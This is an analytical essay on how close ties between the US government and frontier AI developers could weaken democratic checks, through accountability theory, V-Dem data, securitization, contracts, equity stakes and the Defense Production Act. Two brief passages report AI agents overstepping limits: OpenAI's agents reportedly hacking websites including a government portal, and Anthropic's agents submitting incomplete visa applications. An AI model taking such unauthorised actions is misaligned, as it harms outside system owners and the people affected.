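# How close ties between government and AI developers could erode pluralism inside a democracy

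## What internal pluralism is and how a government and its AI developers can fuse

A country has internal pluralism when it contains several centres of power that can oppose the government and survive doing so. In the United States these include Congress, the courts, the states, newspapers, universities and large private companies. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, are a recent addition, and most of the leading ones are American.

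A liberal democracy with a leading share of the world's most advanced AI (a "democratic AI pole") can seem safer than an autocracy with the same power, because its press, courts and voters can correct its rulers. That safety depends on all three staying independent. A government that comes to see AI as a matter of national survival has strong reasons to form close ties with AI developers, and those ties could weaken these checks.

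### Polyarchy and the three directions of accountability

The idea that democracy depends on many centres of power owes much to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. In *Polyarchy* (1971), he used "democracy" for the ideal of a government fully responsive to citizens who are political equals, and "polyarchy", or "rule by many", for the real regimes that come closest to it. In a polyarchy, almost all adults may take part in politics, and people may organize openly against those in office. He argued that a government tolerates its opponents when suppressing them would hurt the government more than tolerating them, which is more likely where wealth and the means of force are widely distributed.

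Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, offer a way to sort the resulting checks. They define accountability as the actual constraints on a government's use of power, through a duty to justify its actions and the possibility of sanctions. Voters and parties provide vertical accountability by constraining rulers. Courts, legislatures and other oversight bodies provide horizontal accountability by constraining the executive. The press and civil society provide diagonal accountability, and can scrutinize any branch of government, including legislators and judges.

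In this scheme, journalists can expose misconduct but cannot punish it, so their reporting constrains a government only if a voter, judge or legislator acts on it. The three directions of accountability can also change at different times. Lührmann and colleagues find that in South Africa, horizontal accountability began to improve in 1984 under attempts at reform from above, and diagonal accountability only in 1990. Vertical accountability reached higher scores only after the 1994 elections. Decline can presumably be just as uneven, so elections may stay fair for years after a legislature has stopped questioning the government.

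### Why companies count, and why they are an imperfect check

The fourteen indicators behind the diagonal index of Lührmann and colleagues do not include businesses outside the media, but there is a good case for counting them. A rich company that does not depend on the government can hire lawyers, sue an agency, employ people who have left public service in protest and publish what officials asked it to do. It can also decline to sell. The engineers who would have to build a surveillance system can make it slower and more expensive to obtain, while a newspaper can only describe it. Frontier developers have unusually strong power of this kind because few others can supply what they make. Anthropic used it when it refused the Pentagon's terms for its models, and the dispute led to two opposite court rulings.

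Such a company needs other institutions to survive its refusal. In 2025 President Trump issued executive orders against law firms that had represented his political opponents. Four federal judges ruled that the orders violated the firms' free speech rights and other constitutional protections, and the Justice Department appealed, according to *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual report on democracy around the world (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The firms could fight the orders because they had private resources and access to courts that could rule against the government.

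Companies are also an imperfect centre of power, because nobody elects them. Sharma and Monalisa, in an opinion column for *The Indian Express*, point out that citizens can vote a government out and challenge its laws, while frontier developers make many of their most important decisions internally, where citizens cannot see them and can barely influence them. A company may resist a government to protect its users, or to escape a safety rule that those users would support, and it may stop resisting if offered a large enough contract. Its independence helps pluralism mainly by obstructing others, and does not make the company a representative of the public.

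### Five dimensions of fusion

State–developer fusion is the loss of independence between a government and its AI companies, and it comes in degrees. The term is not standard in political science, and the dimensions below are a working scheme for describing fusion.

- Money: the government may be one customer among thousands, or the customer whose contracts keep the company alive. Subsidies and permits belong here too, since an official who grants them can usually withdraw them.
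- Legal compulsion: every company obeys general laws. Compulsion grows when officials can order one named company to hand over data, build a product or stop selling one, and it grows further when no judge has to agree.
- Personnel: a few people may change jobs between a company and an agency. At the far end, the same small circle takes the decisions on both sides.
- Secrets: a developer may do no classified work at all, or may keep part of its staff behind clearances that forbid them to tell their own colleagues, or the public, what they are building.
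- Ownership: this runs from no public stake, through a minority shareholding, to full nationalization.

A company can score high on one dimension and low on the others. A regulated electricity utility is under heavy legal compulsion but has few secrets. An arms manufacturer with a single large customer depends on the state for its income and keeps many secrets, though private shareholders own it. Ownership may even be the least informative of the five dimensions, because a government can control a company's main decisions without holding a share, an arrangement called soft nationalization. A centralized project, in which only one organization in the country may train the most advanced models, would probably score high on most of the five. Writers on AI disagree sharply about whether its safety benefits would justify that.

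Turkey shows how far a government can reach through money and compulsion. Nancy Bermeo explains in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that holding companies dependent on government contracts owned many of the country's media outlets, so journalists had to choose between free expression and a job. More than eighty lost their jobs during the Gezi Park protests of 2013 alone. A law also allowed the national intelligence service to collect "all information, documents or data from any entity in Turkey" without asking a judge. The pressure on the media outlets came through their parent companies' other business. An AI developer whose investors or suppliers hold large public contracts could face the same kind of pressure, even if it sold nothing to the government itself.

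Influence can also run from company to state. Sharma and Monalisa describe a "fusion of public authority and private technological power", in which governments remain formally sovereign but increasingly see, classify and predict through systems that private firms built. Their main example is Palantir, which sells operational software for defence, intelligence, immigration and policing. The column offers an argument without measurements, but the mechanism is plausible because an agency that cannot work without one supplier is in a weak position to regulate it. Influence in either direction has a similar effect on pluralism, since two centres of power that might have opposed each other become one. The remedies differ, however, because a rule that protects companies from government coercion does nothing about a company that has captured its regulator, and may make the capture easier.

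Many ties between governments and AI developers are harmless or useful. A government that never buys AI, employs nobody who understands it and cannot obtain information from developers will regulate it badly. Worrying fusion begins when either the government or the developer can no longer refuse the other, and outsiders have no way to find out.

### The claim as a chain

The claim that close ties could erode pluralism is easier to test when broken into a sequence of steps. Like the five dimensions, this sequence is a tool for analysis.

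1. The government declares a threat, such as a rival power's progress in AI, that seems grave enough to justify exceptional measures. This step fails if Congress and the public disbelieve the threat, or believe it and insist on ordinary procedure anyway.
2. Decisions about AI move to the president and the security agencies. They may stay where they were if Congress writes detailed rules of its own, or if a court finds that the executive has exceeded its powers.
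3. Developers lose the ability to refuse. A company with plenty of other customers and a judge willing to hear its case may well keep that ability.
4. Secrecy hides what the government and the developers do together. Leaks, inspectors and compulsory reports to Congress all work against this.
5. Press, courts and voters act too late, or not at all. A timely injunction or a lost election can still break the chain here.

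Each link can fail, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the five links had a 70 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the chain would hold about 17 per cent of the time (0.7⁵). The 70 per cent is arbitrary, and the true figures may be much higher for the later links, because one cause can act on several of them. For instance, an administration that dismisses inspectors makes secrecy easier to keep and also deprives courts and reporters of evidence.

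Pluralism can also erode without every link in the chain. A government could take control of its AI developers openly and with voters' approval, and the number of independent centres of power would still shrink. Evidence against one link therefore weakens the claim but does not refute it.

### Executive aggrandizement

This chain would be part of a broader process that the political scientist Bermeo calls executive aggrandizement, in which elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one, through institutional changes that make it harder for the opposition to challenge them. It is slower than a coup, and the executive stays in place. Its defining feature is that the changes are legal. A legislature or the electorate votes for each one, or a freely elected official legally decrees it, and the leader can present the result as the will of the people.

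That legality helps explain why the last link in the chain might hold. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman, 2021) draws on sixteen cases from Latin America, Eastern Europe, Africa and the United States and identifies three mechanisms: polarization, the ruler's control of the legislature, and incremental abuses that divide and disorient the opposition. When each step is small and arguably lawful, the people who might resist disagree about whether resistance is warranted.

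State–developer fusion only partly fits this pattern. In Bermeo's cases, the executive changes institutions by statute, referendum or decree, which all leave a public record. Many of the ties between a developer and a government would instead be contracts, classification decisions and private conversations. No law would have to change, so the process might be harder to notice than it was in Turkey.

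Past recoveries from democratic backsliding give some ground for optimism. Bermeo judges today's mix of backsliding easier to reverse than the coups and frauds of earlier decades. Nord and colleagues estimate that roughly 70 per cent of episodes in the current worldwide wave have been reversed, mostly around the end of the first electoral cycle. A check that acts after ten years may therefore have much less left to restore.

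### How strong the checks are now

V-Dem measures the American starting point in the most detail. It asks more than 4,200 experts worldwide to judge matters that official statistics can't settle, such as whether a legislature would investigate illegal conduct by the executive. Most answers are on a scale from 0 to 4. A statistical model combines them into one estimate with a margin of uncertainty, adjusting for raters who are stricter or less consistent than others. V-Dem's main summary score, the Liberal Democracy Index, runs from 0 to 1. Its electoral component follows Dahl's polyarchy, and its liberal component covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and judicial and legislative checks on the executive.

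The United States scored 0.79 in 2023, 0.75 in 2024 and 0.57 in 2025, when it fell from 20th to 51st place among 179 countries. Nord and colleagues report that a drop of the same size took over four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in India under Narendra Modi.

The fall was uneven. The index of legislative constraints on the executive fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a single year, while judicial constraints slipped from 0.90 to 0.84. Freedom of expression, which includes the media, fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025, but freedom of association barely moved. Elections contributed almost nothing to the fall because V-Dem re-scores its election indicators only in election years, so the 2025 figures carry over the judgement on the 2024 vote. By these measures, Congress is the weakest American check and the courts are much stronger. The scores do not cover AI companies, and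 Nord and colleagues do not attribute the decline to AI. The scores are relevant here because they describe the bodies that would have to notice a fusion and stop it.

Even within V-Dem, researchers disagree about how far to trust these findings. In a commentary printed with the report, four of the project's five principal investigators say the report uses inflated language, neglects uncertainty, and sets arbitrary cut-offs between types of regime. The headline claim that the United States is no longer a "liberal democracy" depends on one of these cut-offs. But the four defend the underlying data and describe the US decline as the largest in a single year in the country's history.

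Little and Meng (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*. They looked at indicators that need no expert judgement, such as how well incumbents do in elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide democratic decline over the preceding decade. They suggested that either leaders had become subtler or the experts had become gloomier. Freedom House, an American organization that publishes its own country ratings, replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that the two sides disagree because they use different ranges of indicators.

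In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether pessimism about democracy worldwide affects how experts rate their own country. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, 88 per cent of whom believed that democracy had declined worldwide. Half, chosen at random, answered a question about the world before rating the trend in their own country. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave an average of 0.31, against 0.35 for the others, a gap too small to distinguish from chance. The same prompt did make them significantly gloomier about local restaurants. The result is somewhat reassuring, although some of the researchers help to run V-Dem and only about a fifth of its experts took part. The survey also dates from 2024 and concerns pessimism about the world, so it does not rule out that experts on the United States, many of whom live there, let their own politics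 influence their ratings in 2025.

Executive aggrandizement makes this dispute hard to settle. If its steps are lawful and small, it can't be detected by counting stolen elections or murdered journalists, and sceptics cannot easily check the expert judgments needed instead. For the United States in 2025, Nord and colleagues do have some countable evidence. They record 225 executive orders against 49 laws, almost all of which were on minor matters, and the dismissal of inspectors general at 17 or more agencies. These counts support the direction of V-Dem's scores, but they cannot confirm the size of the drop or the claim that American democracy is back at its 1965 level. The congressional elections of November 2026 will be the experts' first chance to re-score the electoral indicators under the present administration.

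## How national-security framing moves decisions to the executive

Power can begin to shift when a government declares a grave threat. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described this process as securitization, in which someone presents an issue as a threat to survival and others then accept exceptional measures against it.

### Who declares the threat and who must accept it

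The person who declares the threat (the "securitizing actor") is usually someone with authority, such as a minister. The thing under threat (the "referent object") is often the state, but it can be an industry, a religious community or the climate. The declaration remains a "securitizing move" until a relevant audience accepts it. The actor can then go beyond ordinary rules, for instance by taking special powers or suspending civil rights.

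The theory does not address whether the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an introduction to the subject, points out that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do. People accept accidents as a fact of life, while governments have used terrorism to justify large-scale surveillance.

The audience is the least developed part of securitization theory. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka note in *'Securitization' revisited* (2016) that the 1998 book gives only vague criteria for when an audience has accepted a security claim. They distinguish moral support from a formal mandate, such as a vote in the legislature. In 2003 Tony Blair lacked the British public's support for invading Iraq but won the vote in Parliament. A president who already has broad powers under old laws may need neither public support nor a new vote.

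### How officials and companies adopted the language of a race

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) traces the idea of an AI race with China through speeches, hearings and company documents. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a 2025 hearing, he said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style regulation. President Trump ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

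Companies used the same language when the government asked for comments on that plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that state AI laws could undermine national security. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic supported the goal of American dominance and asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, but it also wanted federal agencies able to assess powerful models quickly. Abiri argues that this language serves companies that want less oversight. He chose his quotations to support that argument, so they are evidence that powerful people used this language, but not of how much it influenced their decisions.

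*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) coded 25 American texts from government bodies, technical experts and the press, separating the language of threat from the language of risk. Threat language names an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional action. Risk language describes more diffuse dangers that regulators can manage over time. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, mentioned China 696 times. Militarization accounted for 10.67 per cent of the codes assigned to that report, against 1.60 per cent for President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Regulation accounted for 3.34 per cent in the report and 20.32 per cent in the order. The two documents are of different kinds and were written four years apart, so they are weak evidence of a trend, but they show that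 American officials had more than one way to talk about AI and security.

The president still made the decisions when AI policy was framed in terms of risk. Biden's executive order on AI used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry during the Korean War, to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and tests. Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, and Congress voted on neither decision.

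By 2026, the race with China had become an argument against slowing AI development. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to South China Morning Post's *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026). In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, along with Elon Musk, asked the industry to slow down. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump replied two days later that whoever wins with AI wins. AI companies had helped to make the race a reason for speed, and Trump was now using that reason against some of their leaders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told Congress in 2023 that a pause would hand power to America's adversaries.

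Whoever first declares a threat may not control how others use it, as President Truman also found. He stressed the global danger of communism to win money from Congress for Greece, Turkey and the reconstruction of Europe. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), this fuelled the rise of Senator Joseph McCarthy, whose campaign harmed members of Truman's administration.

At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump acknowledged that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing any form of "globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* gives the phrase as "robust regulation". He is rejecting international rules in the first version and almost any strict rule in the second.

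### Whether the audience has accepted it

Members of both parties in Congress now talk about an AI arms race. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) quotes Representative Blake Moore, a Republican, who worried that "we just keep saying it" without a strategy. Oren and Solomon (2015), in *WMD, WMD, WMD*, argue that an audience can come to accept a threat through this kind of repetition. In their account of the run-up to the Iraq war, people joined in repeating an ambiguous phrase without being persuaded by an argument.

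*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) suggests that abstract threats meet little resistance because people have no direct experience that contradicts them. But Congress has not approved every proposal justified by the AI race with China. In May 2025 the House passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters of the moratorium warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

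The public also seems unconvinced. In a spring 2025 survey by RAND, an American research organization, 37 per cent of respondents called US leadership in AI "critical". A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 found that 80 per cent were concerned about AI. Dan Cassino, a pollster and professor of government, told Roll Call that voters blame data centres for higher energy prices. The public may offer little resistance to measures against abstract threats until those measures have a visible cost.

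Studies done after 11 September 2001 offer better evidence on whether threat makes people accept more government power. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security* (2004), Darren Davis and Brian Silver surveyed 1,448 Americans in the months after the attacks. People who felt more threatened gave less support to civil liberties, but those who distrusted the government were less willing to trade liberty for security, no matter how threatened they felt. In *Threat, Anxiety, and Support of Antiterrorism Policies* (2005), Leonie Huddy and colleagues surveyed 1,549 adults over a similar period and found that threat and anxiety had different effects. People who expected more attacks but were not very anxious tended to support the government's policies. Very anxious people were less supportive of military action and of President Bush.

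Surveys like these cannot show that threat caused the attitudes, but experiments can test this. In experiments reported in *Democracy at Risk* (2009), Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister randomly assigned some participants to receive news about terrorism, and those participants became more willing to restrict civil liberties. The average effect of terrorism on political attitudes is probably small, however. Amélie Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* (2023) pooled more than 300 studies with over 400,000 respondents and found somewhat more hostility to outsiders, more conservative views and more support for incumbents.

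All of this research concerns terrorism, whose victims people can see on television. A rival's progress in AI may frighten people less. Distrust could weaken the effect further. In an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early 2026, a third said neither party would handle AI well.

### What has moved to the executive so far

Joe Khawam, a former State Department attorney, told Roll Call that competition with China is real but that the story of a race is "used to unlock" other policies. Some of these policies would give the president more discretion. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, spoke of an "AI arms race" while his committee considered a bill to let the president waive environmental rules for certain mineral refineries.

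The executive branch has made other decisions without a new law. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would bring data-centre operators in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, under US licensing for advanced chips. Days later Trump threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026) reports. Such a threat can change a company's investment plans before any court reviews its legal basis. The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed voluntarily, and the Super Intelligence Force, whose head Trump chose, also came from the executive branch.

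Congress has contributed to this shift by doing little. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes it as divided and inactive on AI regulation. In remarks published by Senator Banks's office (2026), Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that new legislation scares members and that too few of them understand AI. When Congress does not write rules, the executive decides by default, even if nobody has accepted that there is an emergency.

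But members of Congress have also used the threat from China to write rules of their own. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Mast's committee, accused the administration of trading away export controls in tariff talks, and proposed a law against selling the most advanced AI chips to China. His bill would take a decision away from the president. The committee approved another bill requiring some chips to carry technology that verifies their location. Deregulation, too, differs from executive control, because removing a rule may leave the decision to the company.

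### The garrison state and the ratchet

In *The Garrison State* (1941), the American political scientist Harold Lasswell considered what might happen if a threat lasted for decades. He suggested that power might pass from businessmen, the specialists in bargaining, to soldiers, the "specialists on violence". Because air raids endangered civilians as well as soldiers, the new rulers would organize the whole population for defence. They would also be skilled managers and propagandists, and might keep elections and legislatures largely for show. Lasswell presented this as a possibility that supporters of democracy should prepare for, not a certainty.

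*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026), a recent preprint, makes a similar but less cautious argument. It argues that governments will end up controlling AI because of the kind of technology it is, whether or not anyone plans it.

The economist Robert Higgs proposed a more testable mechanism in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that government grows in a crisis and shrinks only partly afterwards, like a ratchet. New agencies acquire defenders, courts leave precedents, and people get used to powers that once seemed exceptional. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the war against Germany, and President Roosevelt used it in 1933 to close the country's banks during the Depression. Biden's use of a Korean War law to require AI reporting follows the same pattern, although his aim was to oversee developers.

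The Cold War is the strongest evidence against Lasswell. It lasted four decades, and the danger of nuclear war was real, yet the United States did not become a garrison state. Congress never enacted Truman's plan for universal military training, and conscription ended in 1973. The government bought most of its weapons from private companies and never planned the economy as a whole. Aaron Friedberg's *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) attributes this restraint to the separation of powers, organized interests and a widespread dislike of strong central government. Friedberg also thinks it helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union.

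His explanation is reassuring about AI only if pluralism survives, and close ties between government and AI developers could weaken that pluralism. Congress could refuse Truman because it was independent of him. By V-Dem's estimates, legislative constraints on the president fell sharply in 2025.

The end of the Second World War also doesn't fit any simple version of the ratchet. The government closed its Office of Censorship within months and ended most price controls in 1946. Federal spending fell from about 40 per cent of national output in 1945 to about 11 per cent in 1948, close to its pre-war level. But employers went on withholding income tax from wages, a practice Congress introduced in 1943. And in 1946 Congress gave the government a monopoly over nuclear materials and made much nuclear research secret by default.

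Some wartime powers do end, which is consistent with Higgs's argument. Controls that ended quickly, such as rationing, annoyed millions of people every day, while secrecy about nuclear research, which lasted, imposed no burden that most voters could see. If that difference helps explain which powers survive, secret arrangements between a government and AI developers would be more likely to last than public ones.

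The wartime controls also ended because the war did, but experts told Roll Call that they saw no finish line in the AI race. Abiri cites a public chatbot ranking in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. If a lead can shrink that quickly, there may never be an obvious moment to give up emergency powers.

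### A real threat does not settle who decides

Some of the dangers are real. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that Chinese companies and the Communist Party were trying to steal and subvert American AI. The institute lists theft, sabotage and distillation (training an imitation on another model's outputs) among their methods. It advocates tougher policy towards China, so its claim of one coordinated campaign needs independent support. Still, a stolen model could give a rival dangerous capabilities without the cost of developing them. AI can also cause harm without a foreign enemy. Hürriyet Daily News reported that OpenAI's own agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal.

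Others worry that the government and AI companies are too far apart. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), who work at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, argue that defence agencies can barely use the most powerful models for many important tasks because they lack computing infrastructure and buy too slowly. They say China already integrates its AI companies closely with its military, and they recommend closer partnerships. Their laboratory might benefit from such partnerships, but the problem they describe is plausible.

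None of this means the president alone should decide. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a legal duty to report incidents involving released AI systems, modelled on rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous biological research. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also think many AI rules belong to normal politics. But they think a system in which the government registered, monitored and controlled every powerful model would probably require securitization first.

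The best argument for leaving decisions to the executive is speed. If someone is copying a model's weights (the numbers that contain what it has learned), officials cannot wait for a committee hearing. But Congress can grant emergency powers in advance, with an expiry date and a duty to report on their use. Secrecy is harder to deal with, because the evidence for a threat is often classified. The public then has to trust the executive's account, and even members of Congress may see only what the agencies choose to show them.

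## The government's levers over AI developers, from contracts to ownership

A president who wants to influence AI developers has at least seven levers, from buying their products to seizing their property. Procurement usually leaves a company the most independence and seizure the least. This ranking is approximate, since losing a large contract can hurt a company more than the government taking a small stake in it.

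### Contracts and licences

Procurement leaves a company fairly free, because it can decline to sell to the government. Congress provides the money and agencies choose the suppliers. A losing bidder can protest to a court or to Congress's audit office, but most federal contracts let the government cancel at its convenience. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is modest for companies that spend billions on computing.

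The terms of a contract can matter more than the money. According to the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Developers could still refuse, as Anthropic did, but every developer that wanted military work faced the same condition.

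Export licences are harder to avoid. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips may leave the country and who may receive them. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for licences. The act forbids fees for licence applications, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the deal was legally doubtful. But the companies wanted the licences, so they had little reason to sue, and the act exempts these decisions from the ordinary rules on judicial review. That leaves Congress as the main check. Most frontier developers do not export chips themselves, so licensing affects them mainly through their suppliers and their data centres abroad.

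### Voluntary testing and the White House Accord

Companies can also let officials examine their models. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to let a Commerce Department institute test their models. In June 2026, Trump ordered a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before public release, apparently because of their cybersecurity risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The president can create, change or end such a system himself, without a new law.

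Six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) They promised four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems;
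- an internal team to check that the controls work and to fix problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the team and the auditor.

The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called its principles "morally binding". It says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

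On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent will also take part, as Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. So several of the people who ask companies to cooperate also lead bodies that can investigate those companies or buy from them.

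An incident that Clayton described in October shows how this can make a request hard to distinguish from an order. During testing, Anthropic's AI agents had submitted incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton said "we immediately told Anthropic" to help those affected and patch their systems. The instruction was sensible, and Anthropic might have done the same without it, but a company may find it hard to treat a call from the head of US intelligence as optional. Clayton also said that the Force was considering mandatory incident reports.

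On 3 December members of the Force met the signatories and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for introducing the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and they "will aim" to have held a first meeting of the board committees. Outsiders can now check at least some of the companies' promises. But each company chooses its own auditor, and none of the four commitments requires it to publish the results.

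### Officials and executives who change sides

People who work for both a company and the government, or move between them, can align the company with the government without a formal agreement. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including serving executives of Meta, OpenAI and Palantir. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, had joined OpenAI's board a year earlier. Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI.

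Criminal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, but agencies can grant waivers. The Senate can reject nominees for senior posts, though temporary advisers do not need its approval. People who join the government from AI companies also bring expertise it badly needs. The risk to companies' independence is hard to measure, because a company whose directors know what officials want may do it without being asked.

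### Equity stakes

The second Trump administration has announced 43 deals involving shares, or warrants it could exchange for shares, worth about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Analysts told Mint that the legal authority for many of these deals is untested.

The government's largest stake in a semiconductor company is in Intel. On 7 August 2025 Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. About two weeks later, the company agreed to give the government 9.9 per cent of its shares for $8.9 billion, which came from federal awards that Intel had already won but not yet received. The government took no seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Intel's managers formally kept control,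 but the government now profits when Intel's share price rises, while also deciding which chips Intel's competitors may export.

In 2025 the administration let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel only after receiving a "golden share". The share carries no ordinary financial stake, but it lets the president veto decisions such as moving production abroad. This arrangement is closer to soft nationalization than the Intel deal is, although the government owns far less of US Steel than of Intel.

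The government may next take stakes in frontier developers. OpenAI could give it a 5 per cent stake, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). Some reports said officials had also held early talks with Anthropic, but a source told Reuters in July that Anthropic had not discussed government ownership. Trump later told TIME that he would not nationalize the leading AI companies but "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TGCOM24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. A company can refuse to sell its shares, and Congress can restrict such purchases. Courts are a weaker check, because someone harmed by the deal would have to sue.

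### The Defense Production Act

Compulsory orders rest mainly on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president four main powers:

- Priority orders put government contracts ahead of a company's other work. Agencies can attach a priority rating and a delivery date to an order, as the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, explains. An AI developer would have to serve the government first, but would supply the same product as before.
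- Compelled contracts and allocation go further. The president can require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he sets. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper, but it has barely used this power since.
- Information demands require companies to report on their business. Biden's AI order relied on this power, and companies were due to start reporting safety tests in January 2024, as Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*.
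- Financial support includes loans, purchases and subsidies. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion under the Act for 2027, more than twice the $13.1 billion or more that Congress has provided since 2020.

Under the Act, a company that wilfully disobeys a government order can face criminal charges, while one that obeys is protected from claims by customers whose own orders it had to delay. Companies that make voluntary agreements under the Act also gain a defence against antitrust suits. That defence could matter to the Accord's signatories, who have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

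The Defense Production Act defines "national defense" broadly enough to include energy production and critical infrastructure. The libertarian Cato Institute considers the Act a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy, used by presidents of both parties (Grabow, 2026, *The Defense Production Act*). In October 2026 Trump invoked it to spend $150 million on petrol and diesel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). The same month, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (Roll Call, 2026) described spending on projects with Republican support. A president with this much discretion could reward cooperative companies as well as punish others.

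Congress can limit the Act by not renewing it, because most of its powers are temporary. Those powers were due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap law extended them to 11 December, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*.

A longer renewal, H.R. 7688, passed a House committee in April by 41 votes to none. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the bill would allow priority orders and allocation only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. This may be a mild limit, since presidents can declare national emergencies themselves. The bill would also set rules for buying shares. The Pentagon used the Act's subsidy powers in 2025 to buy $400 million of stock in the mining company MP Materials, and some members of Congress asked what the legal basis was. The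 bill would end the waivers that Biden and Trump both used to bypass the Act's requirements for subsidies and purchases, but it would also remove the requirement that Congress approve such spending above $50 million.

### Whether the Act can change or take a model

In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, and lawyers disagreed about what the Act would allow. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, had written in CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* that the Act's application to AI "can be substantial". But he also thinks that if Congress had wanted to make companies supply products they do not ordinarily sell, it should have said so clearly in the law.

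The Act's regulations let companies reject priority orders for items they do not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. If the government demanded an existing model without the developer's contractual limits on its use, the developer could argue that this would be a new product, because it sells nobody a version without those limits. Officials could reply that the product is the same and only the terms have changed. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government here.

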